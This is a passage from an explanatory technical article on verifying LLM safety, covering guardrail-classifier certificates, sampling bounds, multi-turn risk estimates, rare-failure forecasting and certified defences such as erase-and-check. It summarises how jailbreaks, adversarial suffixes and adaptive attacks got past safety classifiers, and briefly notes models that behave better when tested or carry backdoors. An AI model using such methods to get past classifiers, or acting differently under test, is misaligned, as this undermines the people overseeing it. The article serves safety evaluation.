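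φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ, for k = 1, …, K.

Each limit cuts the space along a flat boundary, and the points that satisfy all K limits form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The method learns the boundaries from data and uses them to detect unsafe outputs and steer the model away from such outputs. A follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), examines whether flat boundaries are the right shape. It finds suggestive evidence that two planes are enough to describe its safety categories. Neither result proves that every harmful prompt falls on the unsafe side.

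In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues tried to prove a property of such a region. They trained three guardrail classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. These classifiers are separate models that label prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. They defined harm using 10,000 toxic texts from the ToxiGen data set. They recorded each text's activation vector x just before the final layer and drew boxes around these vectors, again after rotating the axes.

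The final layer computes z = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. It then converts z to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The classifier flags the text if this score is above a threshold τ. The specification is that every point in the box has a score above τ.

This is easy to check exactly. If coordinate i of the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the smallest value of z is

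z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

This is interval bound propagation (IBP) applied to a single linear layer, where it is exact. The sigmoid function always increases, so the lowest score in the box is σ(z_min). For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, with x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.25]. Then z_min = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the lowest score is 0.68. The box passes at a threshold of 0.48 but fails at 0.80.

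The calculation takes a fraction of a second even for a model with 8 billion parameters, because it skips everything before the final layer. It does not show that a new harmful prompt will have an activation inside the box.

### Failures that ordinary testing had already found

The check failed for all three classifiers, both with one box around all the texts and with several boxes around clusters of similar texts. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the classifiers have "safety holes" and that red-teaming cannot replace verification. Their other results make that conclusion hard to support:

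| Classifier | Threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 texts | Toxic test texts flagged | Gaussian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 100% | 80% |

For every classifier, at least one text used to build the boxes scored far below the threshold. A box that contains such a text must fail, because the box's lowest score can be no higher than that text's. Running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts was therefore enough to determine the result for the single boxes. Kezins and colleagues correctly cite the low-scoring texts as evidence that the failures are real. However, ordinary testing found these failures and identified the actual texts, which the box calculation cannot do. A smaller test, in which the Llama classifier flagged all 100 toxic texts, had missed the failures.

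The results for clusters are less clear. The clustering algorithm can leave unusual texts out of every box, so the low-scoring texts may not explain these failures. The paper also gives one result for each set of boxes, which doesn't show how many individual boxes failed.

Some of the boxes also contain harmless texts. To test how well the boxes captured toxicity, the researchers rebuilt them from 9,900 toxic texts and checked which of 100 other toxic texts and 100 harmless ones fell inside. The GPT-2 box contained 83% of the toxic texts, but its precision was only 56%, which means that at least 44 of the harmless texts were inside too. A classifier that labelled everything correctly would violate the specification by giving those harmless texts low scores, so failure on this box is not evidence against the classifier.

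The Llama box, by contrast, contained few harmless texts but only 23% of the toxic ones. Even if it had passed verification, the guarantee would not have covered most new toxic texts. Using several boxes raised the share of toxic texts covered to at most 28%, but precision fell from 89% to about 64%.

Kezins and colleagues attribute the 23% to the larger model spreading its representations of harm widely, although they also note that boxes fit poorly in high dimensions. The number of dimensions may explain much of the result. A new text falls outside the box if even one coordinate is lower or higher than in all 9,900 earlier texts. The chance of this is about 2 in 9,901 for each coordinate. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so if they were independent, only about 44% of new texts would fall inside. The same calculation gives 86% for the standard GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, close to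 the 83% observed. Fitting the rotation to the 9,900 texts probably lowers the figure for Llama further.

A deeper problem is that the region and the final layer depend on the same activations. The earlier layers may give a disguised harmful request an activation like that of a harmless text. The request would then lie outside the harmful region and get a low score, so the classifier would miss it without violating the specification.

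### Coverage under a fitted distribution

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a probability distribution. They fitted up to three Gaussian distributions (bell curves in many dimensions) to the toxic activations and calculated what share of the fitted distribution the classifier would flag. If one of these distributions has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then z follows an ordinary bell curve with

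mean = w·μ + b

variance = wᵀΣw.

A threshold of 0.80 corresponds to z = ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39. If z has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the classifier flags 73% of the distribution. With several Gaussians, the coverage is the average of their flagged shares, weighted by how much of the data each represents.

This gave the coverage figures in the table, which are 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but real toxic texts may not follow that distribution. BERT flagged 86% of the toxic test texts and Llama flagged all of them, both more than their coverage figures. These test results are not precise estimates either, because the test set had only 100 texts and the researchers also used it to choose the thresholds. But the gap for BERT is too large to ignore, and it could come from a poor fit or from differences between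 the two sets of texts. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts score above the threshold would help distinguish these explanations without assuming a Gaussian distribution.

For Llama, the fit also leaves out correlations between coordinates, because estimating all of them would take far more texts. Correlations can make the true variance of z larger or smaller than the fitted variance, so the 80% figure could be too high or too low.

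Lowering the threshold improves coverage but makes the models flag more harmless texts. With a threshold of 0.13, BERT's coverage rises to 100% after rounding, although at least one of the 10,000 texts still scores only 0.070, and BERT flags 59 of the 100 harmless test texts. With a threshold of 0.15, GPT-2's coverage rises to 98%, and it flags 83 of the 100 harmless texts.

### From a failing point back to a prompt

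When a box fails, the calculation gives the corner with the lowest score. Kezins and colleagues' claim that turning such a point back into a prompt is "fundamentally impossible" is too strong as a general statement about activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama, different prompts almost surely give different activations. It also presents SIPIT, a method that recovers the exact prompt from activations at one layer by working from left to right and trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

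SIPIT needs the vectors at every position, while the guardrail study keeps only one vector for the whole text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also starts from the vectors at all positions, notes that the correct answer is unique and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

More importantly, these methods start from activations that a real prompt produced. There are finitely many prompts up to any given length but infinitely many points in a box, so almost every point, probably including the worst corner, comes from no prompt. Kezins and colleagues are therefore probably right that the corner cannot be decoded. Safety depends on whether any harmful prompt has an activation in the low-scoring part of the box. Finding such a prompt requires a search over prompts, as in an attack, and a single forward pass can confirm that its activation is there.

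### Thresholds and changes of meaning

A guardrail classifier's verdict changes abruptly at its threshold. With τ = 0.80, it flags a text with a score of 0.801 and passes one with 0.799. This does not prevent a proof over a region, as long as the scores in the region stay clear of the threshold. As with LipsLev, a limit on the model's sensitivity then gives a safe radius. If z is above its threshold by a margin m, and moving the input by a distance r changes z by at most L·r, the verdict stays the same within a radius of

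m/L.

Texts closer to the threshold get a smaller radius or none, and the system can treat them as uncertain.

A margin is less help when the correct verdict changes abruptly with the wording, as it does for a non-smooth property. Take the earlier sentence about painkillers and wine, with and without "not", and let D be the distance between the two embeddings. A correct classifier has to put the two sentences on opposite sides of its threshold, say with a margin of m each. Over the distance D, z must therefore change by at least 2m, so L must be at least 2m/D. The safe radius is then

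m/L ≤ D/2.

Increasing the margin doesn't change this limit, because L has to increase with it. If the two sentences are 0.1 apart, the radius can be at most 0.05. A paraphrase might be 0.3 away, so the proof would not cover it. A ball large enough to include the paraphrase would also include the sentence with the opposite meaning.

A more complicated region could include the paraphrase and exclude the negated sentence, but whoever draws it must already know which texts belong inside, which is the judgement the classifier was supposed to make. Training the embeddings to keep opposite meanings apart would increase D, but someone would still have to show that the separation holds for untested sentences. Casadio and colleagues do not expect a perfect embedding to exist, because no program can compute similarity of meaning in general.

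A non-smooth property can still have a precise specification if a person or a reliable program assigns the correct verdict to each text separately. The two painkiller sentences would then have different required labels. Running the classifier on every listed text shows whether it meets the specification, but the result covers only those texts.

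## What sampled testing establishes

If testers pick texts at random, they can also draw conclusions about how often the model fails on texts they did not test, but not about whether it ever does. These conclusions are confidence bounds, which are limits on the failure rate that hold with a stated probability, such as 95%.

### A test without failures

Suppose a model fails on a randomly drawn prompt with probability p. It then passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a failure rate of 1% passes 100 trials 37% of the time, so 100 clean trials do not rule out that rate. It passes 300 trials only 5% of the time. The 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

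(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, which is 2.996 before rounding.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Expected failures in 100 million queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2.95 million |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 100,000 |
| 3 million | about one in a million | about 100 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but a clean run of this length cannot show that.

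A test without failures must be much longer than the deployment itself to justify expecting a deployment without failures. For N queries to have at least a 95% chance of passing without a failure, the failure rate must be below about 0.051/N. Establishing that takes about 58N trials without a failure (3/0.051 is about 58). A service that expects 100 million queries would need nearly six billion such trials.

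### When some trials fail

For non-zero counts, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give its definition. If x of n trials fail, the two limits solve

Σₖ₌ₓⁿ C(n, k)·p_lowᵏ·(1 − p_low)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2

Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k)·p_highᵏ·(1 − p_high)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. In words, the lower limit is the failure rate at which x or more failures would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would be that unlikely. For 3 failures in 3,000 trials, the interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%.

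With no failures, the interval runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This upper limit is higher than 3/n because the interval splits its 5% chance of error between its two ends. Two reports on the same test can therefore give different bounds if they use different formulas.

### Assumptions about prompts, checker and model

The trials must be independent draws from the distribution of prompts that matters. Suppose 3,000 test prompts consist of 30 questions in 100 paraphrases each, and the model treats all paraphrases of a question alike. The test then amounts to 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. If developers fix every failure and run the same 3,000 prompts again, a clean result is also not good evidence about new prompts, because the developers have fitted the model to the test.

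The model also has to be tested with the same settings it has in use. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to a single prompt and found no harmful ones at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

The bound also depends on the checker. If the checker detects only half of all failures, 3,000 trials without an alarm give a bound of 0.2%. False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. A checker that wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 raises about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million trials. If the model's failure rate is one in a million, about three of the alarms are real failures, and someone has to review all the alarms to find them.

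Finally, the model must behave the same way under test as in use. If it can recognise tests and behaves better during them, it can pass any number of trials, and the bound describes only its behaviour in tests. A backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in the model, can defeat sampling in the same way.

### Prompts chosen by an attacker

An attacker does not draw prompts from the test distribution. Let D(x) be the probability of drawing prompt x, and f(x) the probability that the model fails on it. Sampling bounds the average failure rate,

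Σₓ D(x)·f(x),

whereas an attacker looks for a prompt with a high f(x). Suppose a model always fails when a prompt contains a certain odd phrase, and one ordinary prompt in 10 million contains it. A test of 3,000 prompts will almost certainly be clean, and its bound of 0.1% will be correct. Anyone who knows the phrase can still make the model fail every time.

The bound is still useful after a limited change in the prompts. If no prompt becomes more than c times as likely as before, no term in the sum grows by more than a factor of c, so the failure rate can't either. A bound of 0.1% becomes 2% for c = 20, but for c = 1,000 it becomes 100%, which rules out nothing. The attacker in the example makes the phrase 10 million times as likely, so the bound doesn't limit the failure rate in that case.

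### Certificates for random conversations

Testers can bring some attackers within the bound by describing how they behave as a probability distribution. In October 2025, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, did this for conversations in which a user approaches a harmful goal through several questions. They took 68 goals from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Of these, 28 concerned chemical or biological harm and 40 concerned cybercrime. For each goal they collected 100 related but less harmful questions, written by language models, and linked those with similar meanings. They then defined four ways to draw a sequence of questions at random:

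- Random order: any question can follow any other, and some come with known jailbreak text, which is meant to get round a model's safety training.
- Linked path: each question has a link to the one before it.
- Path to the goal: a linked path whose last question is close in meaning to the harmful goal.
- Adaptive path: the choice of the next question depends on whether the model refused the last one.

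For each goal and each distribution, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations. GPT-4o judged whether any answer was catastrophic, meaning that it revealed what the harmful goal asked for. They then computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of such an answer. These are the median limits for the cybercrime goals:

| Model | Random order with jailbreaks | Linked path | Path to the goal | Adaptive path |
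|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral-Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |

The highest median lower limit was 72.1%, which corresponds to catastrophic answers in 42 or 43 of the 50 conversations about a typical goal. If GPT-4o's judgements are mostly right, this is strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 was unsafe under that distribution.

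The same design cannot show that a model is safe. Even if all 50 sampled conversations are harmless, the upper limit on the rate of catastrophic answers is 7.1%. For the chemical and biological goals, Claude-Sonnet-4's median interval was 0.1–10.6% under all four distributions, which corresponds to one catastrophic answer in 50 conversations. Each model has 272 intervals, one for each combination of goal and distribution. At 95% confidence, up to 14 of them would be expected to miss the true rate, so the most extreme individual results are less reliable than the medians.

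Each certificate covers one random procedure. For gpt-oss-120b, the median lower limit was 8.6% with jailbreak text and 31.8% on the adaptive path, so its measured risk depends heavily on which attacker the testers assume. The adaptive attacker follows a fixed rule and picks from the same 100 questions, so the certificates don't cover a person who writes new ones. None of the distributions estimates how real users behave.

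Wang and colleagues also compared their results with fixed tests. For cybercrime, each model had 160 combinations of goal and distribution. Depending on the model, the certified lower limit was more than five percentage points above the failure rate for single questions in 95 to 157 combinations, but above the rate for fixed sequences of five questions by that margin in only 2 to 38. The comparison is strict because the lower limit, not just the observed rate, has to exceed the fixed result. Still, it suggests that much of the additional risk comes from asking several questions in a row, which a fixed test can also do. The main benefit of random sampling is a known margin of error over a much larger set of conversations.

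### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail test discards information about how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict failures that the test did not find. The researchers measured each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with a particular harmful output. A query that seems harmless after a few tries may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

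The highest elicitation probability usually rises with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln n = a·ψ + b, where ψ = −ln(−ln Q(n)).

They estimate a and b from the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the line to larger n. Every tenfold increase in queries then divides −log Q(n) by the same factor. For example, if Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, −log₁₀ Q(n) falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The forecast is then 2.67 for 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.2%, and 1.78 for 100,000 queries, a probability of 1.7%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect this pattern in many cases but does not guarantee it for a particular model.

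In their main experiments, on instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

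Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, because that takes only a single forward pass, but the model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and searched them for keywords. Forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

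They also studied multiple-choice questions in which one answer was power-seeking or self-preserving. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The gap was smaller in the cases where a forecast is most useful, when no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above one half. In those cases, the forecasts were off by 0.14 and the simpler method by 0.18.

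Small probabilities can add up to a large overall risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the probability that at least one does is 86%. Jones and colleagues found a high total risk in their data even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful output. Their forecasts of total risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

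Unlike the bound of 3/n, these forecasts have no stated confidence level. They assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that users do not adapt to the model's answers. The experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test. The method also depends on test prompts that come close to causing a failure. If only an isolated phrase makes the model fail and similar prompts are completely harmless, the ten highest probabilities may give no warning.

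### Probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating the probability of a rare output directly. The tests used transformers with one, two and four layers, with inputs drawn from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters. The rare output was a chosen token that the model scored highest as the next token. Wu and Hilton used 2³² samples (about 4.3 billion) to measure how often this happened, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then compared these measurements with the estimates from each method, which could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs, too few to estimate such small probabilities reliably by ordinary sampling.

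Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in 4.3 billion samples. The Clopper–Pearson interval for four occurrences runs from about 0.25 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the inputs that cause the event have a total probability of 10⁻⁷, and the new distribution makes each of them a million times as likely. About 100 of 1,000 samples then cause the event. Counting each of these as a millionth of an occurrence gives the correct estimate of 10⁻⁷.

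Importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that cause the event, so it is difficult for the same reason an attack is. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash function as random.

Wu and Hilton's alternative, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), extrapolates from the model's activations. It splits the final activation vector of each sampled input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. It then estimates the probability of the chosen token as the share of these vectors that would produce it. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, as they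 are. In their results, importance sampling had smaller errors than QLD, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

These results relied on a correction that is not available in practice. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without this correction in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026). Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because none of the sampled inputs produced them. QLD avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

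Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that approaches a rare event in stages. It starts from a population of activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the token, varies them and repeats. The probabilities of the stages are multiplied, so nine stages with a probability of 1/10 each give 10⁻⁹. The estimates were closer to the truth on average than QLD's but more scattered. Some were much too low because the method samples from a fitted distribution of activations, which did not match the rarest real activations.

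The ranking of the methods depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives a penalty of 6.7 points to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 points to one ten times too high. QLD did better than the staged method under this rule because most of its errors were overestimates. When the two penalties were nearly equal, the staged method did best on the one- and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. None of these estimates is a confidence bound, and each concerns a single token from a very small model.

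### Estimates from the weights

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that has since tried to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains the idea with a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

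The reduction in computation depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If the same inputs met all three, the joint probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than under independence. ARC therefore wants algorithms that derive such relationships from the network's structure. Its researchers conjecture that, given a suitable description of that structure, these algorithms can always do at least as well as sampling.

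Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights without running individual inputs. They summarize the possible activations using averages, covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants, and pass this summary through the network layer by layer. The method resembles bound propagation, but it produces approximations, not guaranteed limits. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the method can reach a sufficiently small average error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

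In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. Its advantage was even greater for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. On networks with eight hidden layers, however, the versions that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling.

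The method also often takes longer to run than sampling, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not optimised the code. A more serious limitation, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, is that the method relies on random weights. It leaves out higher-order statistics, which training can make important. ARC has reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes about the general problem of describing the structure that training creates, and says that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example. The same article adds that ARC has done little concrete work on realistic inputs, such as the requests people send to a chatbot.

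Depth is a problem even for random networks. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd started a contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Its first phase used 32-layer networks, according to the forum post *A technique census of Phase 1*. So far, these methods cannot estimate how often a deployed language model fails.

### Searching for failures

Red-teaming searches for failures deliberately instead of sampling prompts at random. One confirmed failure refutes a claim about all prompts, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Its attempts are not independent draws from a known distribution, so the 3/n bound does not apply. The typo experiments showed that an attack can fail to find a damaging change for about half of the inputs that have one.

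Tests of guardrail classifiers in 2025 showed how much results can depend on who is attacking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes classifiers that screen a language model's prompts and answers. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version. On a fixed set of 10,000 generated prompts, this version stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts.

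Anthropic then let the public attack the new version for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations, and four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. Most attackers failed, so the classifiers made attacks harder. But the average success rate was a poor predictor of what the best attackers could do, and attackers can share a successful approach.

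Automated attacks have also improved. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and got past the classifier that screens prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5. A system that has withstood thousands of hours of human attacks can therefore still fail against a new search method.

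In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates close to zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Many of the original evaluations had used fixed collections of attacks, or attack programs that took no account of the defence, so they measured resistance only to those attacks. A real attacker can study a defence and keep changing the attack until it works.

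## Certificates built from randomly edited prompts

The bounds from sampled tests do not cover prompts that an attacker chooses. Randomized smoothing addresses this by putting the randomness in the defended system, which makes many randomly altered copies of each prompt, classifies every copy and returns the majority answer. Because the attacker does not control the alterations, a large enough majority on one prompt can guarantee the same answer on every prompt within an edit budget, the number of words or tokens the attacker may change.

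### Voting over masked copies

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved a guarantee of this kind for images with randomly hidden pixels. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted it to text. Their method, RanMASK, replaces random words with a mask symbol and uses a classifier trained on masked text.

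Suppose a text has h words, each mask leaves k of them visible, and an attacker replaces d words. The chance that a random mask hides all the replaced words is

ρ = C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. Now apply the same mask to the original text and to the attacker's version. If the mask hides every replaced word, the two copies are identical and get the same label. Only the remaining share of masks, 1 − ρ, can produce different labels. If a share p of all masks gives the winning label on the original text, at least p − (1 − ρ) of them give it on the altered text. The label is therefore certain to keep its majority if

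p − (1 − ρ) > 1/2.

For a 20-word text with 80% of the words masked, four words stay visible:

| Words replaced | Chance that all are hidden | Vote needed on the original text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | more than 70.0% |
| 2 | 63.2% | more than 86.8% |
| 3 | 49.1% | impossible |

With two replaced words, ρ is 3,060/4,845, so an attacker can change at most 36.8% of the votes. A label that starts with more than 86.8% of the votes therefore keeps more than half. With three replaced words, even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that the label keeps a majority.

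The argument holds whichever words the attacker replaces and whatever the new words are, so it covers misspellings and unrelated words as well as synonyms. The box certificates for word substitution, by contrast, need a list of permitted substitutes. Smoothing also works with classifiers too large for bound propagation, because it only requires running them.

The certificate applies only to the voting system, so the underlying classifier, run once on the full text, may still change its label after a single edit.

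### The confidence bound on the vote

A 20-word text with four visible words has only 4,845 possible masks, so a computer could try them all and find p exactly, but a 40-word text with eight visible words has about 77 million. Zeng and colleagues therefore sample masks at random and replace p with a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit.

In the example with two replaced words, 90 winning votes out of 100 are not enough for a certificate, because the 95% lower limit for p is about 83.6%. With 900 out of 1,000, the limit rises to about 88.3% and the certificate holds. If the vote is unanimous, 22 copies are enough.

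This limit concerns the vote over all possible masks. A deployed system counts only a sample of the votes, so it can pick the wrong winner when the vote is close. Levine and Feizi handle this with a separate statistical test, which lets the system abstain if no label has a clear lead.

Smoothing takes a lot of compute because it runs the model on many edited copies of each prompt. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) compares its own method with a standard version that needs about 2,000 forward passes per input. The certificates it proposes need less compute, but their guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over inputs rather than for each input.

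### Results for masked and shortened texts

Zeng and colleagues report certificates that cover any change of five words for more than half of the news items in AG News. For SST, the figure is two words. Masking more of the text allows certificates to cover more changed words but leaves fewer words for classification. In tests of RanMASK on AG News, *MaskPure* (2024) found that raising the masked share from 40% to 90% increased the median number of certified words from one to five and lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 91.1%.

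Some of these certificates depend on an estimate. Zeng and colleagues multiply the attacker's share of votes, 1 − ρ, by a factor β, the probability that a copy gets the winning label when at least one of the replaced words is visible in it. This is valid if β is known for the words that the attacker will replace, but in practice researchers estimate it, and *MaskPure* uses p for β.

In the 20-word example, a vote of 85% would pass with this estimate, because 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.368 is 0.537. But if the two replaced words are the most informative ones, and the classifier errs only on copies that hide both, then β is 1 and the guaranteed vote is only 48.2%. For an AG News text of 38 words, about the average length in that dataset, with 90% masked and five words replaced, the strict condition requires a vote of 94.6%, and the estimated one about 90.2%.

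Masking leaves the number of words unchanged, so its certificates cover only replacements. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random words instead, which also gives certificates for insertions and deletions. It did better than RanMASK on four of five data sets, both in ordinary accuracy and in how many altered texts each certificate covers. Results were mixed on AG News, the data set with short texts. Masking reduces accuracy more when classifying sentiment than when classifying topic. On the IMDB film reviews, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50% when it masked 95% of the words.

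### Erase-and-check

Majority voting protects every label equally, but a filter for harmful prompts only needs protection against attacks that make harmful prompts look harmless, since attackers have little reason to do the reverse. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, use this asymmetry in a method called erase-and-check.

Many automated attacks append a string of odd tokens to a harmful request. To counter them, erase-and-check removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. The system runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions checked is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the system also blocks it with any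 such addition. The proof involves no sampling when the filter is deterministic.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on harmful prompts without additions, so measuring it requires no attacks. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of 520 harmful prompts. With DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, they certified all 120 test prompts. Those 120 successes imply, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 97.5% on new prompts from the same source.

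A majority vote over the same shortened versions would certify additions of at most d/2 tokens, because more than half of the versions would have to be flagged, while erase-and-check needs only one.

The number of versions depends on where the attacker may add tokens. These are the counts for a received prompt of n = 30 tokens and a limit of d = 6:

| Permitted addition | Versions to check | Growth |
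|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 tokens at the end | 7 | d |
| One block of up to 6 tokens anywhere | 166 | nd |
| Two blocks of up to 6 tokens each | about 11,000 | (nd)² |
| Up to 6 tokens scattered anywhere | 768,212 | nᵈ |

With DistilBERT on one GPU, checking for a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six, on harmless prompts that averaged only about 14 tokens.

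Checking a random sample of the shortened versions is faster but provides no certificate. Kumar and colleagues attacked the DistilBERT filter with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to choose the added tokens. Suffixes of 20 tokens got every harmful prompt past the filter when it checked only the full prompt. When it also checked a random 30% of the shortened versions, it detected more than 90% of the harmful prompts.

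### False alarms

The more versions of a harmless prompt the filter checks, the more likely it is to flag the prompt by mistake. If each check had an independent false alarm rate of 0.1%, seven checks would block 0.7% of harmless prompts and 166 checks would block 15%. Real versions of a prompt resemble each other, so their errors are not independent, but more checks still block more harmless prompts. With Llama 2 and up to 20 tokens erased from the end, 97% of harmless prompts passed. Accuracy fell faster when the erased block could be anywhere in the prompt, and Kumar and colleagues tested blocks of only up to 12 tokens in that case.

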